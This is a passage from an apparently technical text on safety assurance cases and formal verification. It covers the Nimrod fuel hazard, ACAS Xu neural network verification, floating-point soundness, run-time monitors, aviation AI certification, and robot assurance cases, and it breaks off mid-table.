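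It is less certain that a table like this would have changed the decision. "Open" already marked an unresolved doubt, and the project team overrode it. Defeaters help only if an organisation refuses to approve a claim while one is outstanding, or at least makes a named person defend the decision to go ahead. The table would still have made the override harder to hide, because whoever wrote "Tolerable" would have had to put an answer next to each row.

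*MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's current manual on air safety cases, includes two precautions directly relevant to H73. It requires authors to explicitly address higher-risk activities, such as in-flight refuelling, because a single argument for the whole aircraft can obscure the precautions that one activity needs. Its worked example also marks "all credible Hazards have been identified" as an assumption that authors have to justify elsewhere in the safety case.

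### Language models as reviewers

Few people want to review a safety case thoroughly, though a language model at least processes every page it is given. According to Yu and colleagues, the case for a single air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and its reviewers may comment more on its presentation than on its argument.

Yu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, each linked to the faults it should reveal and to possible corrections, and built their prompts from these rules. The models then reviewed several assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The researchers scored the reviews on coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and grouped the strengths and weaknesses they saw by topic. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed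 by GPT-4.1. The models found some real faults, but they also made things up and wrote comments too general to help an author. The researchers concluded that people still have to refine the reviews.

All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is weak evidence of what the best models could do in late 2026. The choice of measures will matter for newer models too, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative and still miss the one gap that leads to the loss of the aircraft. In a better experiment, researchers would hide a known fatal gap in a long case and its supporting documents, then count how often a model finds it and how many false alarms it raises.

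Even a weak language model would probably have helped in the Nimrod case. It could have flagged to the people at the handover meeting that 40% of the hazards were open, although searching the reports for the word "open" would have shown this too. It would have had more trouble finding a hazard that was in the aircraft but in none of the documents. Other researchers use language models to write assurance cases and to propose defeaters. If the same model writes a case and then reviews it, the review may miss the same problems as the case, just as two protection systems can share a flaw when their designers misunderstood the reactor in the same way.

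### Would a proof have caught it?

The relevant requirement is easy to formalise. Let F(b) mean that fuel can reach bay b, and H(b) that bay b contains a surface hot enough to ignite it. Then the requirement is

for every bay b, not (F(b) and H(b)).

A computer could check this for a whole aircraft in a fraction of a second. H is true for the No. 7 tank dry bay because the hot duct runs through it, so the result for that bay depends on F. If the modeller records that couplings can leak, F is also true and the tool reports a violation. If the modeller assumes that couplings do not leak and that any overflow runs clear of the aircraft, F is false and the proof succeeds for that bay, even though the real aircraft is no safer.

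Attempting a proof might still have helped, because a proof needs its assumptions in writing. Anyone who maintains a Nimrod would immediately doubt the assumption "couplings do not leak" on reading it. But the benefit comes from writing the assumption down and showing it to a maintainer, and a good safety case would have included both steps without formal logic. Proving the aircraft's software correct would have made no difference, because the fault was in the pipes.

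The hard part is determining F and H for each bay. Engineers do this with a zonal hazard analysis, examining the aircraft compartment by compartment to find how the systems in each one could affect others nearby. AAPWG, a British military working group on ageing aircraft, advises that an aircraft that has been modified or has been in service for some time will probably need such an analysis of the whole airframe. The Nimrod met both conditions. Once engineers have recorded the results for every bay, a formal check is useful because they can easily repeat it after each modification. Had they run it when the new duct was added in 1979 and the refuelling equipment in 1989, it would have flagged the No. 7 tank dry bay both times, provided somebody had entered that couplings leak.

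## Aircraft collision avoidance by neural network

A trained neural network has no parts that an inspector could recognise, unlike the Nimrod's dry bay, where anyone who looked could have seen the hot duct and the fuel pipes. The network is a formula with thousands or even billions of numbers, which a training program adjusts until the outputs roughly match a set of examples. Nobody chose any one of these numbers for a reason, so reviewing them one by one is pointless. Researchers who want to prove something about such networks often start with ACAS Xu, because its networks are small and engineers can say fairly precisely what the networks should do.

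ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it takes the distance, direction, heading and speed of another aircraft (the intruder) and gives its own aircraft (the ownship) one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

The designers computed the best advisory for a huge number of situations in advance, using a probabilistic model of how encounters develop, and stored the results in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Other researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate it, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.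 Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 units and five outputs, which makes 13,305 adjustable numbers. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks fit into 2.4 MB.

The table has finitely many entries, but the networks also produce an output for every situation in between. Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests can't rule out a bad output between the tested points. The networks they examined were an early prototype, so the faults described below are not known to exist in any aircraft in service.

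### A property in words and in numbers

Katz and colleagues wrote a verification program, Reluplex, and used it to check ten properties of the networks. The third says that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". As constraints on the inputs, "directly ahead and flying towards" becomes

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.

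Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, and ψ is the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's. Both angles are in radians, so ψ = π means the aircraft fly in opposite directions. The speeds are in feet per second. The network outputs five scores, one per advisory, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score. The constraint on the output is therefore that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

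The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that meets all the input constraints but still makes the network give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 applicable networks in just under eight hours.

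### Why the solver has to split cases

Each unit in these networks takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to the result. Without this function, the whole network would be a single linear formula, and linear programming, a fast standard method, could determine whether the constraints have a solution. ReLU makes each unit either active, outputting z when z is positive, or inactive, outputting 0 otherwise.

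Once a solver has fixed the case for every unit, the problem is linear again. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of cases, as many as in the earlier example of state explosion. Practical solvers avoid checking most of them by calculating bounds on each unit's output.

A network with one input and two units is enough to show how. Let x lie between −2 and 2, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), y = h₁ − h₂.

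The property to prove is y ≤ 1.2.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. Since x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, h₁ lies between 0 and 3. Likewise, h₂ lies between 0 and 2, so y is at most 3 − 0 = 3. This bound is correct but too weak, because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and no single x produces both.

A better method bounds h₁ and h₂ in terms of x. On this range, h₁ never rises above the straight line from 0 at x = −2 to 3 at x = 2, which is 0.75x + 1.5, and h₂ is always at least 0 and at least x. Together these give y ≤ 1.5, with the worst case at x = 0, which is a tighter bound but still not a proof.

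So the solver splits on the first unit:

- If h₁ is inactive, x is at most −1. Then h₂ is inactive too, and y = 0.
- If h₁ is active, it equals x + 1. Because h₂ is at least x, y is at most (x + 1) − x = 1.

In both cases y stays below 1.2, which proves the property. The solver checked two cases instead of four because it didn't have to split on h₂. One case fixed the state of h₂, and in the other a simple bound was enough. If the property had been y ≤ 0.8, the search would have ended with a counterexample such as x = 0, where y = 1.

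Reluplex works on the same principle but searches differently. It extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming by letting a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive.

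### The problem is NP-complete

No refinement of this kind is likely to work quickly on every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is an NP-complete problem. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the list of active and inactive units can serve as the certificate, because linear programming can quickly confirm that some counterexample fits it. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

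Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that is known to be NP-complete, into a question about a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not c" is 1 − c. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

equals 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it is not. With n clauses, the sum of these terms reaches n only if all of them are satisfied, so a verifier that can tell whether the sum ever reaches n has solved the puzzle.

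A network's inputs can also take values like 0.5, which the translation has to exclude. One way is to require a − ReLU(2a − 1) = 0, whose only solutions are 0 and 1. The formula Katz and colleagues print for this step allows 0.5, but the theorem is correct. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

Like Rice's theorem, this concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. In 2017, Reluplex ran for about 110 hours on the first of the ten ACAS Xu properties and still could not decide it for four networks. Today's best tools decide every instance of all ten properties, taking at most two minutes per instance.

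### What verifiers could do in 2026

That comparison comes from an annual competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The main track had 3,373 instances, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them. It combines straight-line bounds like the ones above with case splits, and runs many of them in parallel on a graphics processor.

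| Task | Adjustable numbers per network | Instances | Solved by the best tool | Proved / refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 139 / 47 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 418 / 662 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 18 / 0 |
| Classifying small images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% | 139 / 39 |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 127 / 33 |
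| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 80% | 0 / 36 |

A high solve rate does not mean that the networks are safe. Most of the sentence properties were false, and no tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of instances. The VGG-16 network is by far the largest, but some of its 18 properties concern changes to a single pixel. The CIFAR-100 set excludes instances that a basic method could already prove. In a harder set of 60 instances, α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve almost a third within 1,000 seconds, and the best tool solved 63%.

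Most of the image properties have the form "if no pixel changes by more than ε, the classification stays the same". Developers can train networks so that more of these proofs succeed, but the networks become less accurate. One network used in the harder set, which classifies images into ten categories, got 57% of test images right. Its answer was both right and provably stable, when each pixel changed by up to 8/255 of its range, for only 35% of the images.

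The verification tools may also be wrong. A counterexample is easy to check, but a tool that reports that none exists usually provides no proof that another program could check. Ladner and colleagues therefore included some instances with known answers, and α,β-CROWN lost points for one answer on such a set. The runner-up, Vibecheck, lost none, although its developers had the coding assistant Claude Code write it over two months. For many of the other instances, the right answer is unknown unless someone finds a counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require a checkable proof with every claim that no counterexample exists, much as the seL4 project can pass its proofs to a small independent checker.

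Little of this carries over to large language models. The vision transformers in the competition use the same basic architecture as language models, but their designers cut them down to two or three layers and about 70,000 adjustable numbers. The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. The sentence task is the closest in subject, as it concerns whether a chatbot recognises that a user is asking if it is human, or that a medical question is risky. However, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes this list as input. The proof applies only within the smallest box that contains the lists for a given set of rephrasings, so a new rephrasing may fall outside it.

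Two difficulties are more serious than size. These proofs cover a single run of a network on inputs close to a known example, whereas a language model produces a long text by running repeatedly on its own output. Also, without a formal definition of "harmful", a proof can show at most that the answer stays the same when a user adds a typing error.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

The proof that the small network above never outputs more than 1 is correct for real numbers. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a limited number of digits, and with rounding the claim is false. In the common 32-bit format, take

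x = 1 + 3 · 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.00000036.

The exact value of x + 1 lies halfway between two numbers that the format can represent, and the standard rounding rule gives the larger. Subtracting x is then exact, so the network outputs 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. This tiny error sends the aircraft the wrong way if it turns left for scores up to 1 and right for scores above 1.

Floating-point errors can add up in a large network. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that people can also search for them deliberately. They altered images within limits where a verifier had guaranteed a stable classification, and the network misclassified them. The verifier's guarantee assumed exact arithmetic, but networks in use run on floating-point arithmetic.

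*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the usual precautions against rounding error, such as widening a verifier's bounds slightly, are insufficient. A verifier may correctly bound the exact, unrounded output while the deployed network produces a value outside those bounds. The order of additions alone can change a result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 is 1, and a graphics processor may add the terms in a different order from the computer used for verification. Every verifier known to the researchers has this weakness. They expect a solution to need strong assumptions about the hardware and software that run the network, ideally a fixed order of operations and known rounding rules.

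The competition's organisers ran into the same problem when deciding which counterexamples to accept. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the original constraints with no tolerance when one fixed version of a standard program runs the network. Counterexamples that miss the output constraints by up to 10⁻⁴ still earn points but can't override another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the standard program also rounds.

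For an aircraft, this gap is manageable because engineers can keep the processor and compiled code unchanged. They can also prove a stricter property than they need, such as y ≤ 0.99 instead of y ≤ 1, and separately show that rounding error stays below 0.01. Each remedy adds a claim to the assurance case that engineers must recheck whenever the hardware changes.

### Good advice and safe flights

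The third ACAS Xu property requires the network to advise a turn when the aircraft are approaching head-on and are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart. Their speeds add up to at least 1,940 feet per second, so even from 1,800 feet they are within 500 feet of each other after 0.7 seconds. In that time, a turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship sideways by less than 20 feet. If they are at the same altitude, the advice comes too late to matter. The property is a reasonable check on the network's consistency, but it doesn't require the turn to be in a sensible direction, and proving it gives almost no evidence about whether the aircraft will collide.

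A proof that the aircraft stay apart has to model the motion of both. Each advisory changes the ownship's heading, which changes the network's next input, and this closed loop continues for a minute or more. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the loop safe under very favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

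Their method avoids reasoning about the inside of the network. Before each decision, it rounds the aircraft's relative position, headings and speeds to a grid, so that the network only ever sees a limited set of inputs and the verifier can simply run it on each one. The search then works backwards:

1. Start from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation. Divide these situations into small groups.
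2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, for each possible advisory.
3. Run the networks on those earlier positions, and keep the ones where they really give that advisory.
4. Repeat. If nothing is left, no flight leads to this group of near-collisions. If the trail goes back to more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, there is a complete flight that starts normally and ends in a near-collision.

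A coarse grid gave 1,267,200 groups. The search usually found a dangerous flight in less than a minute, and Bak and Tran confirmed such flights using the original networks without the grid. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship, which starts turning as soon as the intruder is in range but can't get out of the way. In another, more worrying flight, the intruder is catching up from behind and the ownship is already moving clear of its path when the system turns the ownship back into it.

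Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same ideal assumptions. A batch contained about 17 near-collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but when one was climbing or descending towards the other, there was on average one near-collision in every 14 batches. In 150 million same-altitude simulations, no near-collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

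Despite these results, an aircraft may still be safer with the system than without it. The system's designers judged it by how much it reduces near-collisions over a realistic mix of encounters, and a system can do well by that measure while causing a few near-collisions that would not have happened otherwise. Bak and Tran chose encounters from the whole operating range, including combinations of speeds that may be rare in practice. But the claim "no near-collisions under ideal conditions" would have been false in an assurance case, even with valid proofs for most of the ten properties.

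They also obtained one positive result, proving in 32 minutes that the loop is safe for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof applies to the version that rounds its inputs and checks for collisions once per second. To rely on it, an engineer would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft, which would also have the benefit of making the network behave like a large table. At 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a near-collision.

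### When the specification is missing or wrong

People wrote the ten properties based on what they thought a collision-avoidance system should do, and at least one property was wrong. The second property says that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The eighth property also failed, but there the network was at fault because it disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain it. The verifier's output looks the same in both cases, so a person has to decide whether the property or the network is wrong.

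Engineers can settle many such disputes about ACAS Xu by checking the lookup table, but a network that reads camera images has no such table. Checking that its output is stable under small changes to an image is only a partial substitute, because this covers only images close to ones that somebody has labelled.

Some of the competition's tasks use another substitute. In one, a network generates artificial camera images from the true distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that stand for the surroundings, and the network being checked estimates the distance from those images. The verifier can then check a meaningful requirement, that the estimated distance stays close to the true one, for every value of the five numbers. This adds the assumption that the generator can produce every image that matters. If its training pictures had no fog, the proof may not cover fog. Deciding whether the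 generator is good enough again requires tests and expert judgement.

### Using the network only where it agrees with the table

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues described a design that uses the network only in regions where a verifier has shown that it agrees with the table, and keeps the table for the rest. They did not try to show that the network is right everywhere.

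Engineers divide the space of possible inputs into small boxes. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network gives only advisories that the table also gives in that box. The engineers delete that part of the table if the proof succeeds, and keep it if the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time. In flight, a small program works out which box the current situation belongs to and uses the network if that box was proven, or the remaining table if it wasn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof fails for 5% of a 2 GB table. The aircraft would have to carry about 100 MB of table, plus the networks and a record of which boxes were proven.

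This makes the assurance case much simpler. Its main claim is that the combined system gives the same advice as the table. A failed proof increases memory use but doesn't make the system less safe. Because the table is the specification, nobody has to write a separate list of properties and risk getting it wrong. The approach still depends on the table being good, and on the verifier, the rounding and the program that picks the box being correct.

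How much of the evidence about the table carries over also depends on what "agrees" means. If the network and the table always give identical advice, the combined system behaves exactly as the table would, and all the evidence carries over. Near the border between two advisories, however, engineers may have to accept either one. The combined system can then produce sequences of turns that the table never would, so engineers have to check the closed loop again.

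### Run-time monitors

Damour and colleagues' design fixes before the flight where the system will use the network, whereas a run-time monitor makes that choice during operation. Lui Sha described the general pattern, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. The switch depends on the set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The complex controller may stay in charge only while no action it could take before the next check would move the system out of that set.

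For example, a neural network might be flying a small drone towards a wall. If the drone never exceeds 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it can always stop within 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres. A monitor checks the distance to the wall ten times a second, so the drone covers at most 1 metre between checks. If the monitor starts braking whenever the distance is 11 metres or less, the drone never hits the wall. The proof is by induction. If the distance is more than 11 metres at one check, it is more than 10 at the next, which still leaves room to stop. The proof does not depend on the network, so it holds however large or opaque the network is.

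A monitor of this size is simple enough that an assessor might give it some probability of being perfect, like the simple channel in Littlewood and Rushby's argument. The remaining assumptions are about the brakes, wind, distance sensor and speed limit. If the network and the monitor share a faulty sensor, both can fail together. The monitor also prevents the drone from flying, even slowly, through any gap that would bring it within 11 metres of a wall. A better rule would take the drone's actual speed into account, but it would make the monitor more complicated.

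This pattern is harder to apply to collision avoidance. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the fallback has to be a manoeuvre, and whether it works depends on what the intruder does. Bak and Tran note that no system can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that deliberately steers for a collision. The set of recoverable states can therefore be defined only by making an assumption about other aircraft, which the monitor can't enforce.

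### Aviation guidance in 2026

DO-178C and similar guidelines expect developers to trace software back to written requirements. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes machine-learned functions as inferred from data instead of coded from requirements, so this tracing does not work for them.

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, opened its first consultation on rules for artificial intelligence in November 2025 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and, according to EASA, responds to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply this framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. When EASA (2026) presented its approach to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific in September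 2026, it still listed the first text as a proposed amendment and the latest edition of its technical guidance as a "Proposed Issue 03".

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for this rulemaking, is based on the previous edition of that guidance. That edition covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, so it may not be enough for an unmanned aircraft that carries out a network's turns without human approval.

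The industry's own standard is also taking a long time. SAE International, which sets engineering standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. So far it has published a list of definitions and a statement of concerns about the current approach to certification. Its main document, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE, is a process standard for developing and approving aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) give a target date of June 2026, but the committee's own page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft due by 31 December 2026.

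Industry is already trying out formal verification on components with less at stake than collision avoidance. The networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition use sensor readings from flight to estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Some of their properties are monotonicity requirements, under which the estimate must not move the wrong way when certain readings shift in one direction. An engineer can write such a rule without knowing how long any particular part will last. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and six other tools solved all 62 instances, and 17 of the 62 properties turned out to be false.

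## Inspection robots: placing proofs inside an assurance case

A robot usually runs several kinds of software, and no single verification tool suits all of them. Engineers may be able to prove a route planner correct and check the battery logic exhaustively, but only test the camera. These results come from different models and depend on different assumptions, so someone has to show that together they support a claim about the whole robot. Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues used an assurance case to do this for an inspection rover in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (2021).

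The rover explores a square grid indoors and visits every cell that is hotter than expected. A vision system reports obstacles, and an infrared sensor reports hot cells. A goal agent picks the hottest unvisited cell, and a planner works out routes that avoid the obstacles. If the battery is too low for the trip, the goal agent picks the charging station instead. The team invented the rover for the study and did not fully implement it, so its safety case is an interim one based on the design.

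### From hazards to formulas

The team identified 25 hazards. The two at the top are losing the rover and finishing the inspection before it has visited every hot cell. Three requirements follow from them:

- R1: The rover does not run out of battery.
- R2: The rover does not collide with an obstacle.
- R3: The rover visits every hot cell that it can reach.

A rover that never left its charger would satisfy R1 and R2, so R3 rules out a design that is safe but useless.

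The team split these into more detailed requirements for the components, 28 in all, and rewrote each one in FRETISH, a restricted form of English. A NASA tool called FRET translates FRETISH into temporal logic, which describes how a system changes from step to step. One requirement says that the rover must select the charging station "whenever the recharge flag is set to true". FRET turns it into

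H((recharge ∧ (Y ¬recharge ∨ FTP)) ⇒ goal = chargePosition).

H means "at every step so far", Y means "at the previous step", and FTP is true only at the first step. The formula therefore restricts the goal only at the step when the flag switches on. Suppose the flag switches on at step 5 and is still on at step 6, when the goal changes to a hot cell. The formula is still true, but an engineer who took the English to mean "as long as the flag is on" would see a violation. FRET can reveal such differences by explaining and simulating a formula. The team found this useful because many simple-looking requirements raised questions about their exact meaning.

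### A different tool for each part

The team gave components contracts, which state what a component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. CoCoSim translated the design for Kind 2, a model checker, which checked whether the contracts implied the requirements for the whole rover. The team used Event-B for the planner. Event-B is a successor to the B method used for line 14, and it proves invariants instead of searching through states.

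| What the team tried to show | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1 follows from the contracts of the battery monitor and the hardware interface | Kind 2 | Proof in under 20 seconds |
| R3 follows from the contracts of the hardware interface and the reasoning agent | Kind 2 | Proof in minutes for a 3 × 3 grid and in hours for 4 × 4; no result for larger grids after several days |
| A simple implementation of the goal agent meets its requirements | Kind 2 | Most proofs in under a second, but the choice of the hottest cell only up to 4 × 4 |
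| Planned routes avoid known obstacles, and the rover takes the shortest | Event-B | Proof, mostly automatic, without the state explosion that stopped Kind 2 |
| R2 holds for the whole rover | None | No proof, because there was no model of the vision system |

The Event-B result about obstacles is the nearest thing to a proof of R2. It says that

for every planned route p and every cell x in p, x ∉ Obs,

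where Obs is the set of obstacles that the planner knows about. If the vision system misses a chair, the chair is not in Obs, and the planner can send the rover straight into it without violating the theorem. To conclude that the rover does not collide with anything, the assurance case also needs evidence that the vision system reports every obstacle in time and that the rover stays on its route.

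The choice of tools also changed the design. The engineers replaced pairs of coordinates with single index numbers, which the tools could handle more easily, and made the remaining charge a visible output so that they could state R1 in terms of it. These changes took little work because nobody had built the rover yet.

### One branch, from the hazard to the theorem

The team recorded the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. In plain words, the branch about the battery runs as follows:

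- The risk of losing the rover is acceptable.
  - The rover does not run out of battery (R1). Other branches deal with collisions and the remaining causes.
    - The formula for R1 means the same as the English sentence.
    - CoCoSim's results are trustworthy.
    - The models in the different tools describe the same design.
    - The verification result for R1 is valid, given what it assumes about other components.

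The theorem directly supports only the last claim. The other claims need reviews and arguments about the tools. For example, engineers compared the models by hand wherever no automatic check existed, and the team argued that CoCoSim translates the design correctly.

A simplified version of the battery theorem shows what it assumes. Let b be the remaining charge, d the charge needed to reach the next goal, and r the charge needed to get from that goal to the charger. The rover sets out for the goal only if b > d + r, and otherwise it drives to the charger. The invariant is that at every stop the rover has more than enough charge to reach the charger. If this is true at the start, it stays true, because a rover that drives to a goal arrives with b − d, which is more than r. The invariant also ensures that a rover that drives to the charger gets there, so the battery never runs out.

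Suppose the software counts one unit of charge per cell. The rover has 20 units, the goal is 8 cells away, and the charger is 9 cells beyond it. The software calculates that both legs will take 17 units, so the rover sets out, with a predicted 12 units left at the goal. But the floor is thick carpet, which takes 1.5 units per cell, so the rover reaches the goal with 8 units and needs 13.5 to reach the charger. It stops after five of the nine cells because one of the theorem's assumptions was false.

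The assurance case therefore has to turn each assumption into a claim with its own evidence. Bourbouh and colleagues state some of these assumptions, such as the fixed position of the charger, and the simplified theorem needs a few more:

| The theorem assumes that | The case must show that | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each cell takes at most one unit of charge | This is true on the worst floor and with worn wheels | Measured drives |
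| The software knows the remaining charge | The gauge never reads too high | Discharge tests on old batteries |
| The software knows the rover's position | The rover is in the cell where the software places it | Physical tests |
| A route of known length leads to the charger | Nobody moves the charger or blocks the way | Site rules and a check before each run |
| The navigation software and the hardware interface run at similar rates | The interface does not act on an outdated plan | Timing measurements on the rover's computer |
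| The rover behaves as the model does | The installed software matches the model | Reviews, then tests of the finished software |

If the rover uses more charge than expected, the team plans for it to abort the trip and return to the charger. A run-time monitor could trigger the return, but it would have to detect the excess use while the rover can still get back.

Linking the proofs to the argument required close cooperation between the assurance expert and the verification experts. They had to identify each tool's unstated assumptions, largely without a systematic method. Near, Milicevic and colleagues (2011), in *A Lightweight Code Analysis and its Role in Evaluation*, automated part of this work for a medical device. Their analysis of the device's control software lists assumptions about the code and its environment that engineers still have to justify.

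### Updating the argument after a change

An engineer who changes a robot's software has to find out which proofs and claims still hold. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) automate part of this work for a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A safety controller slows the robot when the dose passes one limit and stops it at a higher one. In both cases, the controller also ignores the operator's commands.

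The functional model describes the controllers as state machines, and a model checker compares their behaviour with the requirements. One requirement is that after a green, amber or red radiation reading, the controller sets the speed to 2, 1 or 0 respectively. The model checker tests this by refinement, as in the seL4 proof. Refinement here checks only that the controller does nothing forbidden, so a controller that froze after a red reading would pass. The team therefore also checked that the controller cannot get stuck, exploring 209 states. Both checks are needed to show that the stop command follows a red reading.

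The probabilistic model adds chance events, such as bursts of radiation and wrong turns. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, uses it to calculate the probability that the robot completes its patrol or enters a forbidden zone, and the expected number of high radiation exposures. For example, if each of four moves has a 1% chance of ending in a forbidden zone, the robot stays out of those zones with probability 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96. If the true chance is 3%, that probability falls to 0.89. PRISM can't determine whether 1% or 3% is right, so the case needs evidence about the real robot's navigation errors.

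A plug-in called PRISM2GSN connects these calculations to the argument. When an engineer saves the file that lists the properties, the plug-in runs PRISM again and rebuilds that part of the argument, with one claim per property and PRISM's result as the evidence. Saving the model file does not trigger an update, so an engineer who changes only the model must also save the properties file, or the argument will still show results for the old model. Engineers also have to link the results from the functional model by hand.

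Rebuilding an argument automatically doesn't correct mistakes in it. One of the published properties should guarantee that warning-level radiation always switches the robot to Caution mode, but its formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)].

This means that, with probability 1, the robot will at some time be in Caution mode while the radiation is at the warning level. A robot that always ignored the first warning and responded to a later one could satisfy this formula, while a good controller would fail it if some patrols met no raised radiation. The rover's assurance case includes a separate claim that the formula means the same as the English, which a reviewer can dispute, but the arguments that PRISM2GSN generates do not.

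The models also do not show whether the robot should stop at all. In the highest-radiation mode, it stops where it is and waits, perhaps for someone to retrieve it. Elsewhere in the paper, Abeywickrama and colleagues describe the same mode as "immediate withdrawal", which is a different response. A proof that the robot stops is evidence of safety only if a hazard analysis has shown that stopping is the better choice.

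The full proposal also includes run-time monitors that would reopen a claim when an assumption failed during operation. After a software update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renew the evidence in order of cost and importance to safety. So far, the team has built only the design-time part, and engineers add the labels for the later stages by hand. The nuclear robot is an illustrative scenario, and the study does not measure whether the tool saves time or prevents errors. It does show that a program can keep one part of an argument consistent with a set of verification results, which is useful because people make mistakes when they copy results by hand.

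### Starting from the beam of a radiotherapy machine

The University of Washington Medical Center treats tumours with a neutron beam. The machine had run for about 30 years without a serious accident when its engineers began to replace the control software. *Toward a Dependability Case Language and Workflow for a Radiation Therapy System*, by Ernst, Grossman and colleagues, plans an assurance case for the new version. *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers*, by Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues (2016), builds one for the new version's central safety property. That property requires the beam to turn off during treatment if any machine setting moves outside the prescribed tolerance, unless the operator has overridden the check.

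This property is about a beam and the positions of physical parts, so the argument has to follow the whole chain from the sensors to the power supply. For each link, the researchers asked the machine's engineers what evidence would be enough: a proof, tests or a review. For the angle of the gantry, the arm that carries the beam around the patient, the chain looks like this:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
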